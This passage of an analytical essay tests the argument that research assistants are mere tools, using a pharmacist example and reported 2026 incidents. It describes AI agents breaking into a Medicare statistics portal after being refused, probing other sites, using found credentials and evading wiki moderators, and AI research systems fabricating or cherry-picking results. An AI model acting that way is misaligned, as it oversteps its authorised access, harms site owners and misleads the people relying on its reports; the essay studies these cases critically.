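| The pharmacist's assistant | A good report on A and B | About twenty minutes | Any request of a type that its developer permits |
| A system with the job of reducing bleeding in the hospital's patients | The patients' health | No fixed end | Whatever it can reach |

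A narrow scope removes some reasons for concern. If the assistant is scored only on the report's accuracy, it gains nothing by placing an order for drug A, because its score is the same whichever drug the hospital stocks. But a developer can accidentally widen the scope, for example by including the pharmacist's rating of the report in the score.

Even a system that aims only to give correct answers can have a reason to change the world. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems learn better when they can choose their own data, and also notes that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. Suppose the pharmacist asks whether A will run short this winter, and the developer scores the forecast by what happens. A system that could place large orders might predict a shortage and then cause one. Scoring answers against a fixed key, as Ding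 and colleagues do, avoids this problem as long as the system can't alter the key. The right answer is then settled before the system starts, so changing the supply of A wouldn't improve its score.

Duration matters because lasting goals give a system reasons to plan beyond its current task. A system that will work on the patients' health for years does better if nobody switches it off, and extra money or computing power is likely to be useful to it. The pharmacist's assistant has hardly any such reasons, because its task will be over in twenty minutes. But twenty minutes is enough time to get past a journal's refusal, and the calculation of 0.09 involved nothing beyond the report. The same model also answers many other people's questions, so a bad habit from training could appear in thousands of runs even if no goal connects them.

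### Limiting the goal and the means

Defenders of the tool position can reply that a research assistant's goal should end with its answer. Bostrom himself described such an oracle. Its makers would give it a stored copy of the internet, a single question and a limited number of computing steps. It would stop as soon as it had answered, and they would reset it before asking another question. He limited it to one question at a time because a system that tried to be accurate across many might manipulate people into asking it easy ones.

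The pharmacist's assistant resembles this design in some ways. It works on one question and stops when it has written the report, and Google's version has a hard time limit. Developers can also train a system to stop earlier. *CaRT* (2025) treats every step as a choice between continuing and giving a final answer, and trains language models to stop once they have enough information for, say, a medical diagnosis. But a system trained this way still has to choose which sources to use before it stops. Unlike the assistant, Bostrom's oracle had a stored copy of the internet, so it never had to send a request to anyone.

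The other reply is to limit the means. The rule in *Before Agents Decide* helps explain why this can work because, as Liu and colleagues say, it can rank the actions available to a system but can't supply a missing one. If the assistant can only query one search engine and read a fixed list of public archives, it can't get past the journal's refusal, however valuable the article is. The rules of chess keep a chess program safe in the same way, and Karnofsky's set of approved actions is based on the same idea.

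An approved action can still cover too much. Permission to open web pages could include opening a pirated copy of the article or trying addresses until one bypasses the paywall. Bostrom's oscillator is also a warning here, because the researchers had approved the parts without thinking of all their uses.

Instead of listing permitted actions, one could instruct the system to have no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that every computer has physical effects. Even a spinning hard drive slightly moves the objects around it. If any such effect counts as infinitely bad, then every option is infinitely bad, and the system has no basis for choosing between them. He thought that saying precisely which effects to rule out was a hard technical problem, but he did not claim that an oracle was impossible to build. People who draw up a permitted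 set avoid most of that problem, because they only have to judge the actions in the set.

Goal pursuit can also lead a system to ask for help. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for weighing the expected benefit of asking the user a question against the effort of answering it. They tested it on medical diagnosis, flight booking, online shopping and the game Twenty Questions, and it consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. In the pharmacist's case, the hospital may well subscribe to the journal. If interrupting her lowers the score by 0.02 and she can supply the article, asking her gives an expected score of 0.97. That is better than using the open database, and better than getting past the refusal if doing so lowers the score by more than 0.02. With penalties like these, an assistant that pursues only a good score would ask her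 for the article.

### An agent for searches and a tool for drugs

The assistant is an agent by Karnofsky's own definition when it searches, because it chooses the look-up that seems most useful and runs it without showing it to anyone first. It is still a tool for choosing the drug, since it leaves the order to the pharmacist. Karnofsky's answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on how well a permitted set limits the searches.

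An assistant that pursues a goal when it chooses what to look up need not have lasting aims. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to think that something must steer the work of answering, but the steering could end when the answer is finished. According to *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group's guide to his book, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. *Tools versus agents* adds that a superintelligent system might need goals at some point during its development even if its makers wanted a tool, and that they would then have to be sure they had removed those goals. That possibility is a reason to test systems, but it isn't evidence that the pharmacist's assistant still has a goal once her report is finished.

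Showing that an assistant has a lasting aim would require evidence that it sacrifices the present answer for something else. For example, it might recommend A even when its own searches favoured B, and do the same for other hospitals whose patients had different needs. A system with only a thin goal of accuracy has no reason to do this, but it may still have a reason to get past the journal's refusal, because that would improve the present answer. Even with proof that an assistant had no lasting aims, we would need to look at what such systems have done to learn how it acts when a server denies it access.

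## What research assistants have done to get information

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was looking up what Australia spends on medicines when it broke into a government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. The argument that a research assistant is a tool because humans act on its reports holds only if nothing of consequence happens before they act. This model broke into the website while it was still gathering information, before anyone had a report to act on.

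### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions like those its users might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026), which reprints much of the company's own account, describes a case in which the question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI never intended to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. But the question would suit any research assistant, and answering it did not require testing anyone's security.

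The model went to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Academics use the portal to look up totals, and it holds no individual medical files. When the model had trouble getting a figure it was looking for, it got into a part of the service closed to the public. There it ran commands, looked through source code and technical information, and retrieved internal files and some aggregate statistics. According to OpenAI, it did all this to find that figure.

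That fits the earlier calculation about the journal article, in which a system got past a refusal only because the article would improve its answer. OpenAI's account contains no evidence of a lasting aim. But the company is interpreting its own records and has an obvious interest in the more innocent explanation.

Australian ministers put more weight on the refusal than OpenAI does. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that blocks were denying the agent access, and his deputy, Richard Marles, compares the agent to someone who scales a fence. OpenAI wrote only that the model "had difficulty obtaining that information". If a model gets round a clear refusal, rather than misreading a broken page by mistake, its developers need to train that behaviour out of it or make it impossible. The ministers and OpenAI agree that the access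 was unauthorised.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

The intrusion happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI didn't notice at the time. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and OpenAI began reviewing its earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. The article draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

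OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person on 1 September, but the intrusion did not come up, according to Guardian Australia reporting cited in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that members of the public can use to report security weaknesses. Staff check that inbox once a day. They saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since August "validating and investigating the facts".

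Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September. His government opened a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce that would also consider whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said OpenAI was reviewing its agent tests back to November 2025.

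The delay before August matters more for the tool argument than the delay after it. The pharmacist can read the history of her assistant's run, which is supposed to be one of her safeguards. OpenAI employs security specialists and had the records of its own model, yet it took nearly eight weeks to find the intrusion, and it looked only because of a different intrusion. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it's hardly surprising that nobody had read this run. Someone who read only the model's answer would have seen a figure for skin medicines, or a statement that it couldn't find one.

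### What OpenAI's own accounts say

It matters a good deal to the tool argument whether the model changed anything on the government server or only read from it. OpenAI has acknowledged, against its own interest, that the model wrote to the server. In an email of 10 September, the company said the model had created a small test file and read it back, and in a later post it said the model "wrote files". The two accounts may differ on how many files there were.

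The email and the post conflict about credentials, such as passwords and keys. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the post lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI learned more between 10 and 28 September, which would be a reason to treat its other reassurances as provisional. It has consistently said that it found no sign of access to patient records.

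The accounts of what happened at three other Australian sites also changed. Marles first said that contact with them appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information, but OpenAI's post describes more concerning activity. At the Victorian Department of Health, its agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and details of how the reporting system was set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been public. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model using a public map also received internal logs. Agents also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though what they downloaded there seems to have been public.

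According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, OpenAI has since added to the list a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks agency, where a model researching wildfires had worked out database details that the agency did not mean to reveal.

### Attempts at other websites

Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, found several similar attempts from the weeks before the Medicare intrusion. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) describes two of them. On 25 and 26 May, agents tried to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library. When their ordinary requests failed, they sent seven that probed the site for weaknesses. On 28 May, an agent looking for education figures on Data USA, a source of American public data, ran into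 errors and made twelve more requests, which included attempts to exploit the site. Transluce found no evidence that any of these attempts succeeded.

In a third case, from Canada, such conduct was a small part of the run. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, count 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them, about one in seventy, were attacks. Someone who checked a random sample of ten would most likely have found no attacks.

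These cases make it less likely that the Medicare intrusion was a freak event. The questions were ordinary, and in New Mexico the probing began only after the normal route failed. But the cases may not be independent. Transluce saw similarities between the Data USA attempt and a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own, so one model, or one round of training, could be behind several of the cases. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

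### What ordinary searching does to other people

Most research runs don't involve an attempted break-in. OpenAI told CNN that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine, such as opening public pages to answer questions (*Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*). A routine request still uses some of a website's capacity, gives its owner some information, and may leave traces behind.

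The largest load that Cable and colleagues report fell on the US Department of Education. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to one of its websites, an average of more than two a second. One of the requests was a crude, unsuccessful attempt at hacking. The agents appear to have been working on a question from a public test of research skills, which asked which of four states had the most school counsellors for each pupil reported as a victim of racial harassment. Answering it takes eight numbers, two for each state, but many copies of a model were probably attempting it at once, as happens in training.

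The department said it had observed no impact on its services. A single run of eighty searches, spread over dozens of sites, would affect it even less. The pharmacist has no reason to worry about the load from her own question, but 2,500 runs of that size would make 200,000 searches, and someone reading one report can't see that total. The load would affect a small archive sooner than a federal department.

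The same episode shows how much a series of requests can reveal. Cable and colleagues had no access to the agents' instructions, but they could identify the question from the requests, which specified a school year, a type of bullying and four states. A public web archive in Portugal had recorded these requests. More than 10,000 of them also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the same question.

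The searches an assistant runs for the pharmacist could reveal what she is working on in the same way, even if none of them contains anything confidential. One query compares the bleeding risks of A and B, the next asks about patients over eighty with weak kidneys, and later ones ask about the price of A and shortages of B. A search company that receives all of them could infer that a hospital with many elderly patients is about to choose between two drugs, which the maker of B would be glad to know. She could have revealed just as much by running the searches herself, but she would have known what she was typing.

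Forms are harder to judge, because submitting one can either just retrieve information or also prompt someone to act. Many public databases require visitors to choose a year and a region on a form before they can see a figure, and submitting it changes nothing. A form on a manufacturer's site might look much the same, but submitting it could lead the manufacturer to send a sales representative to the hospital. An assistant that is allowed to submit database forms therefore needs some way to recognise forms that have other effects.

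Agents have also posted material on other people's websites. Fortune (2026) reports that agents created pages on a German wiki, and that after moderators began deleting them in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others to find. Researchers linked these agents to OpenAI, partly because the activity stopped soon after visitors connected with the company looked at the site. Elsewhere, OpenAI's agents reposted public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission on an online forum, and used login details they found online to get census figures that were already public. OpenAI told the New York Times that none of the incidents at US agencies was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. That may be right, but volunteers on the wiki still had to clean up pages made by agents whose users they had never met.

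### How much the Medicare case proves

A system that is asked only to report can still act on the world, as one case shows. OpenAI asked its model only for an answer, and the model wrote to a government server while working toward it.

The model's search had consequences without any reader's decision in between. The agency's security staff worked through a night to investigate, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. A defender could still say that nothing "of consequence" happened, since Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the statistics were not sensitive. But it would be odd if the argument's safety depended on what happened to be stored on the server. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model would have stopped if the server had held patient records.

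This case is very weak evidence of how often such intrusions happen. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but dividing the known intrusions by that number would be misleading, because in most runs the model probably found what it needed or met a barrier it had no way to get past. Suppose that in a billion runs the model met only a hundred barriers weak enough to beat, and beat fifty of them. It would have broken in once every twenty million runs, but half the time when it had the opportunity. The second rate is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a system near a weakly protected server. The numbers in this example are invented, and the real ones could be far better or worse.

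We don't know the number of intrusions either. OpenAI is still reviewing old tests, and outside researchers can count only the requests that left traces in public records. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This is some evidence that such conduct isn't inevitable, but the finding covers only one country's government. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

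The pharmacist's assistant may not behave like the model in the Medicare case, because a released product has safeguards that the model lacked. But developers train future products on tasks like the Medicare one, and rewarding correct answers can reinforce an intrusion that nobody notices. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether that happened in this case.

### Would a permitted set have prevented it?

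Defenders of the tool position can fairly reply that they were not defending this kind of system. Karnofsky wanted people to approve the ways a program could gather data, and OpenAI says it had not authorised what its model did. On this view, the incident shows what happens without a set of permitted methods, and supports his design.

The reply is right about the design, but its effect depends on what the permitted set contains. A list of approved websites would almost certainly have included the Medicare portal, which exists to provide the kind of figure the model was asked to find. Sorting by task would not have helped either. In August, before the intrusion became public, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, advised individuals to keep AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and few tasks seem less risky than looking up average spending on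 skin creams. The directorate also recommended that a person review and approve what agents do, especially when they deal with other organisations' services. That could have stopped the intrusion, but someone would have had to watch every run.

OpenAI now sets a stricter limit in the research environments where it trains and tests models, blocking live internet access and serving web pages from stored copies. A model that can reach only a copy can't break into the original. It also avoids the ordinary side effects of visiting a website, such as adding load and revealing the question to the owner. OpenAI has also added monitoring that it says would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. Monitoring is a weaker protection because the alert comes after the model has begun to act.

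A model that can read only stored copies is less useful, as the Medicare question shows. A statistics portal often has no page with the answer, because it calculates a table for whatever year, region and drug the visitor selects. If nobody has made that selection before, there is no table to store. The model would then have to report that it couldn't find the figure and suggest that someone query the portal, much as Karnofsky's tool would have done.

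Relying on stored copies would affect some of the pharmacist's questions more than others. The trials and the records study don't change from week to week, so a stored copy would be enough for clot prevention, bleeding and weak kidneys. Prices and supply shortages can change within days, and she added shortages to the plan herself. A hospital could use the stored copy for most of the work and allow live requests to a few price lists and shortage notices, with a rule that the assistant stops at the first refusal and mentions it in the report. In her run, that rule would not have lost any information, because the assistant used the abstract anyway. To measure the loss in general, a developer could give the same few thousand questions to one system with live access and another with stored copies, and compare how many each answers correctly. For the system with live access, only answers reached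 without getting past a refusal would count.

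## Whether the people who read the reports make the decisions

An assistant that read only stored copies could hardly affect anyone except through its report. The tool argument would then depend on its third premise, that the reader can check the report, use it or discard it. The pharmacist can discard it, since nothing stops her from ordering B. It is less clear how often people in her position go against a report, or whether they can tell when they should.

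### Choosing which report to show

The last line of the program Karnofsky sketched in 2011 reports the best action to the user. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that this line is not trivial, because a system could describe the same action in countless ways and needs a standard for choosing one. He considered several standards and thought each would go wrong in a different way.

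One standard is accuracy, meaning that the user's resulting beliefs should match what happens. Yudkowsky took an example from the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that there isn't one, that he will die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, as he asked, and the forecast was accurate, though perhaps only because he believed it.

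Scoring the system on good outcomes would rule out that answer but could reward a false one. Suppose A is better for the hospital's patients, but the pharmacist would hesitate to choose it after reading a balanced report. A system scored on the patients' health would then score higher by exaggerating how much bleeding B causes.

Judging reports by the user's reaction is no safer. Yudkowsky considered a system scored on the user's happiness, and thought it would try to talk people into taking drugs. The closest current practice is training on users' ratings, which can favour reports that agree with the reader. People also seem to choose advisers partly because the advisers agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants saw recommendations from three AI advisers and later chose among the advisers for new tasks. Their preferences moved towards advisers whose recommendations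 fitted their own values. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to supply such an adviser, even if it doesn't train on ratings.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could follow the reasons for a recommendation. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Developers could require explanations that a person can understand, but the system would still need a standard for choosing among them.

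The pharmacist can follow a comparison of two blood thinners, so this last problem hardly affects her. Yudkowsky was writing about a system much more intelligent than its user, and he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. Nothing suggests that her assistant predicts how she will react to different wordings. But it can still influence her, because it decided which studies to describe first and which to leave out.

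### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), published in October, starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) by examining how far experts go along with an AI system that argues honestly for one side. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advice programme for the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend the programme to all its farms or discontinue it.

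The participants faced four decisions, each with two reasonable options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and assess all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. They also had to choose a method of comparison and a way of weighting the data. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that a random draw decided which option each participant's agent would favour, and that nobody told the participants. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent was not allowed to distort the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

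The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence they would have done so about half the time, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to assess to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

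Some analysts had already taken a side before they heard the agent's case. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. So having an opinion beforehand gave them only some protection against the agent's influence.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The main statistical model put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that this was a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. On this evidence alone, the agent's preference may not have affected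 the recommendation.

But the analysts based their recommendation largely on a number, and the agent had influenced how they calculated it. The cooperative wanted productivity to rise by 3 to 4%, and whether the programme reached that threshold depended partly on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue using only the agent's leans on those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

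This is a problem for the tool argument, which relies on a person making the last decision. The analysts kept more control over the last decision than over any other, yet the coin flips had already largely determined it.

The analysts mostly did not describe it like that afterwards. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had about as much influence on analysts who felt in charge as on those who thought the agent had led. We would therefore learn little by asking the pharmacist whether she had made up her own mind about A.

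The trial does not show that the analysts were careless. Both options were defensible each time, so following the agent was never a mistake, and accepting a sound argument is part of exercising judgment. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The answer affects how much credit or blame the analysts deserve, but it matters less for predicting what the cooperative will do, because the result followed the coin either way.

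The trial also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better alone. Mediafax reports that of another 11 who worked without AI, six made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. They had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so we can't tell from the comparison what the agent contributed. But the results do suggest that an organisation could have good reasons to use the agent despite its influence.

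### From an analysis agent to a report writer

The trial covered a single task, and the researchers had strengthened the agent's leanings to measure their effect. An ordinary agent would probably argue less hard, so 86% may well be too high for everyday work. A research assistant also works differently from Claude Code. The analysts could examine the data, run the calculation both ways and argue with the agent as they went along, while the pharmacist went back to her other work and received a finished text.

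In one respect this should reduce the assistant's influence, because it isn't there to answer the pharmacist's objections as she reads. But the analysts at least knew they had a decision to make. During its search loop, the pharmacist's assistant had to make similar decisions about whether to count every bleed or only serious ones, and how much weight to give the records study. If the report doesn't mention these choices, she can't overrule them. The trial measured how often people accept an agent's view on questions they were asked. If nobody asks the reader, the assistant's view prevails unless she thinks of the alternative herself.

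A system can favor certain choices even if nobody tells it to. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an AI analyst to estimate effects from a survey. In the programming language R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, while in Python it reported effects for the whole population. Neither method was wrong, but the choice came from the most popular software for each language, not from the research question. In another of Nesta's tests, the agent's choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had found that the data broke a core assumption of the method, but the agent didn't detect this in any run.

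The topic can also change how an agent works. In one experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same election data, labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unspecified country. The label changed how some agents did the analysis. That can be reasonable, since an analyst who knows something about a country may rightly look harder for certain problems. But the user needs to know that prior beliefs played a part, and the record of an agent's decisions rarely includes those beliefs.

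### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Deference to an AI is easier to criticise when its advice is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes a study by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, released in July 2026, in which 3,132 people across five experiments answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers made the AI suggestions wrong on purpose. People who saw one were much less likely to admit that they didn't know, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

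The experiments were hard on the participants because the assistant was always wrong. Someone used to an assistant that is usually right can sensibly follow it on a question she can't answer herself, and she will do badly in such a test. Still, the rise in confidence is worrying for premise 3, because a confident reader has less reason to check.

Experts also reject good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* reports that radiologists using CheXpert, a system for reading scans, often overrode its confident predictions but often replaced their own better judgments with its uncertain predictions. The system gave them little help in telling when to trust it. The Transmitter reports another case, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without automated assistance. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the system.

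So a high rejection rate would not show that human review is working. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports recommend the wrong drug, and pharmacists reject 20 reports at random and order the other drug instead. On average, they will reject two of the wrong reports and 18 of the right ones. They will then order the wrong drug 26 times, compared with 10 if they had followed every report. If they rejected only 10 reports, eight of them wrong, they would make four mistakes. The pharmacists' power to reject reports makes the hospital safer only if most of the reports they reject are wrong.

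A persuasive report could make that harder. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Those systems were tasked with persuading, whereas the pharmacist asked for information. But Yudkowsky worried about the standard used to select the report, and a standard that rewards agreement could lead a system to use the same ability in an ordinary answer.

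### What checking costs

Some readers check AI-generated answers against the original publications. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2 summarises its interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists, several of whom did this instead of trusting the summaries. They worried that answers could be confident but subtly inaccurate, and that tools might find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

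Ai2 grouped its interviewees' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Correct answers address only some of these concerns. A scientist may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method she asked for, and what files it opened. Ai2 interviewed a small number of people from a network it had built through earlier surveys, and what they said about their habits may differ from what they do on a busy day.

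Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside the AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Most of those searches presumably mattered much less than a hospital's choice of blood thinner, so the pharmacist would probably open more sources than that. Still, the figure shows that providing links isn't enough to make people follow them.

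Suppose the pharmacist's report has 60 citations, and in three of them the source doesn't support the claim. She checks six at random. The probability that all three false citations are among the 54 she leaves unchecked is

54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58 ≈ 0.72

so she has a probability of only about 28% of finding even one. She would need to check 13 to have a better than even chance, and 38 to reach 95%. If each check takes five minutes, six take half an hour, which is already longer than the assistant's whole run, and 38 take more than three hours.

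If she checks six citations and finds nothing wrong, she hasn't learned much. Suppose she initially thought the report was equally likely to have three false citations or none. After the six checks, the probability that it has three falls only from 50% to about 42%.

Spot checks are more likely to find an error when a report has many. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the AI search and research systems it audited. Even at 80%, 12 of the 60 citations would be wrong, and a check of six would find at least one of them about three times in four. Newer systems may well do better than these 2025 ones. But as citations improve, the remaining errors become harder to find by sampling, and readers have more reason to stop checking.

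The pharmacist doesn't have to choose citations at random. Perhaps only four support the central claims about bleeding and weak kidneys, and she could check all four in twenty minutes. This is a good answer for a defender of premise 3, because it uses the pharmacist's expertise where it matters most. It also protects her from the mistake about the records study, since she would see that the assistant had cited an article based only on its abstract.

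But checking citations can't reveal a study the report doesn't cite. Blaze Media's *Even if you don't choose to use AI* (2026), an opinion piece, recalls a warning about WebGPT, an early OpenAI prototype that answered questions from web pages. The warning was that a capable system of this kind might learn to pick persuasive sources instead of representing the evidence fairly. The pharmacist would have to run some searches of her own or read the history of the assistant's eighty searches to find a missing study.

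Selective reporting can be hard to detect in a finished text. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the systems fabricated results when experiments went badly, and ran an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Shah said this took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". The pharmacist's assistant runs no experiments, but leaving out unfavourable studies is much like leaving out unfavourable runs. Shah's team wants such tools to keep logs of what they tried, what failed and what they reported. A suspicious reader who had time to check the log could then find the omission.

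### Two legal tests

Yudkowsky said in 2012 that he had thought a lot about what people gain when a human approves an AI system's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. Courts and regulators have since had to find a workable way to distinguish decisions made by the person from decisions made by the system.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay a loan (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose how it weighted the data, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The argument that a research assistant is a tool because humans act on its reports is very similar.

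The Court rejected this argument. European data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was concerned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the company with the information could deny making a decision and the lender that made it couldn't explain the score.

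American law on medical software uses a different test. Since 2016, some programs that give recommendations to health professionals have been exempt from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the program lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient. The Food and Drug Administration applies this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support.

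Neither rule covers the pharmacist's choice of stock, which is not a decision about a particular person. They are still useful for testing premise 3, because the FDA's test concerns what the software allows a professional to do, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns what the recipients of a score actually do with it. A research assistant that explained its reasoning and linked every claim might pass a test like the FDA's. If hospitals then ordered whatever it recommended, its report would look like a decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA.

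Premise 3 is only that the reader *can* check, use or discard the report, which resembles the FDA's test. This may not be enough, because the analysts in the Anthropic trial could have overruled the agent and mostly didn't. We also need to know what readers do with their access before we can conclude that every consequential change passes through a human decision in more than a formal sense.

Under the SCHUFA test, the same report could count as a decision at a hospital that follows it automatically and as advice at one that examines it closely. The system's developer would have trouble knowing which it had supplied. But it seems right here for the answer to depend on how the hospital uses the report, because whether people remain in charge depends on the people as well as on the system.

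### Deference to human advisers

Defenders of the tool position can accept all this evidence and still deny that the assistant decides anything. People constantly defer to human advisers. We still say that a minister chose a plan her officials drafted, and that a patient consented to treatment when he took the tablets his doctor recommended without reading the trials. If the pharmacist had asked a trusted colleague to compare A and B, she would probably have followed his advice too, and she might not have checked any references.

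The Anthropic trial can't rule out that human advisers have just as much influence, because no group of analysts worked with a human colleague who had secretly been assigned a lean. People also fail to notice influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices affected the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. It would be unfair to call the pharmacist's decision her own when a colleague or a price list has influenced it, but not when an assistant has.

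The people who read the reports do seem to make the decisions, as far as responsibility goes. Under the principle of the new intervening act, a reader's choice still counts as her own as long as the report has properly informed her. The analysts also kept their original view in 40% of the cases where the agent's advice conflicted with it, which shows that they could reject the advice.

Human advisers have a safety advantage over a single widely used assistant because they differ from each other. Imagine a thousand pharmacists choosing between two equally defensible drugs, each with her own human adviser. Half the advisers lean towards A and half towards B. If 86% of the pharmacists follow their advisers, as the analysts did in the trial, about 500 will order A. Now suppose that all thousand use the same assistant and that it leans towards A. With the same rate of deference, about 860 will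 order A. Each pharmacist can give good reasons for her decision, but the assistant's lean has shifted about 360 orders from B to A.

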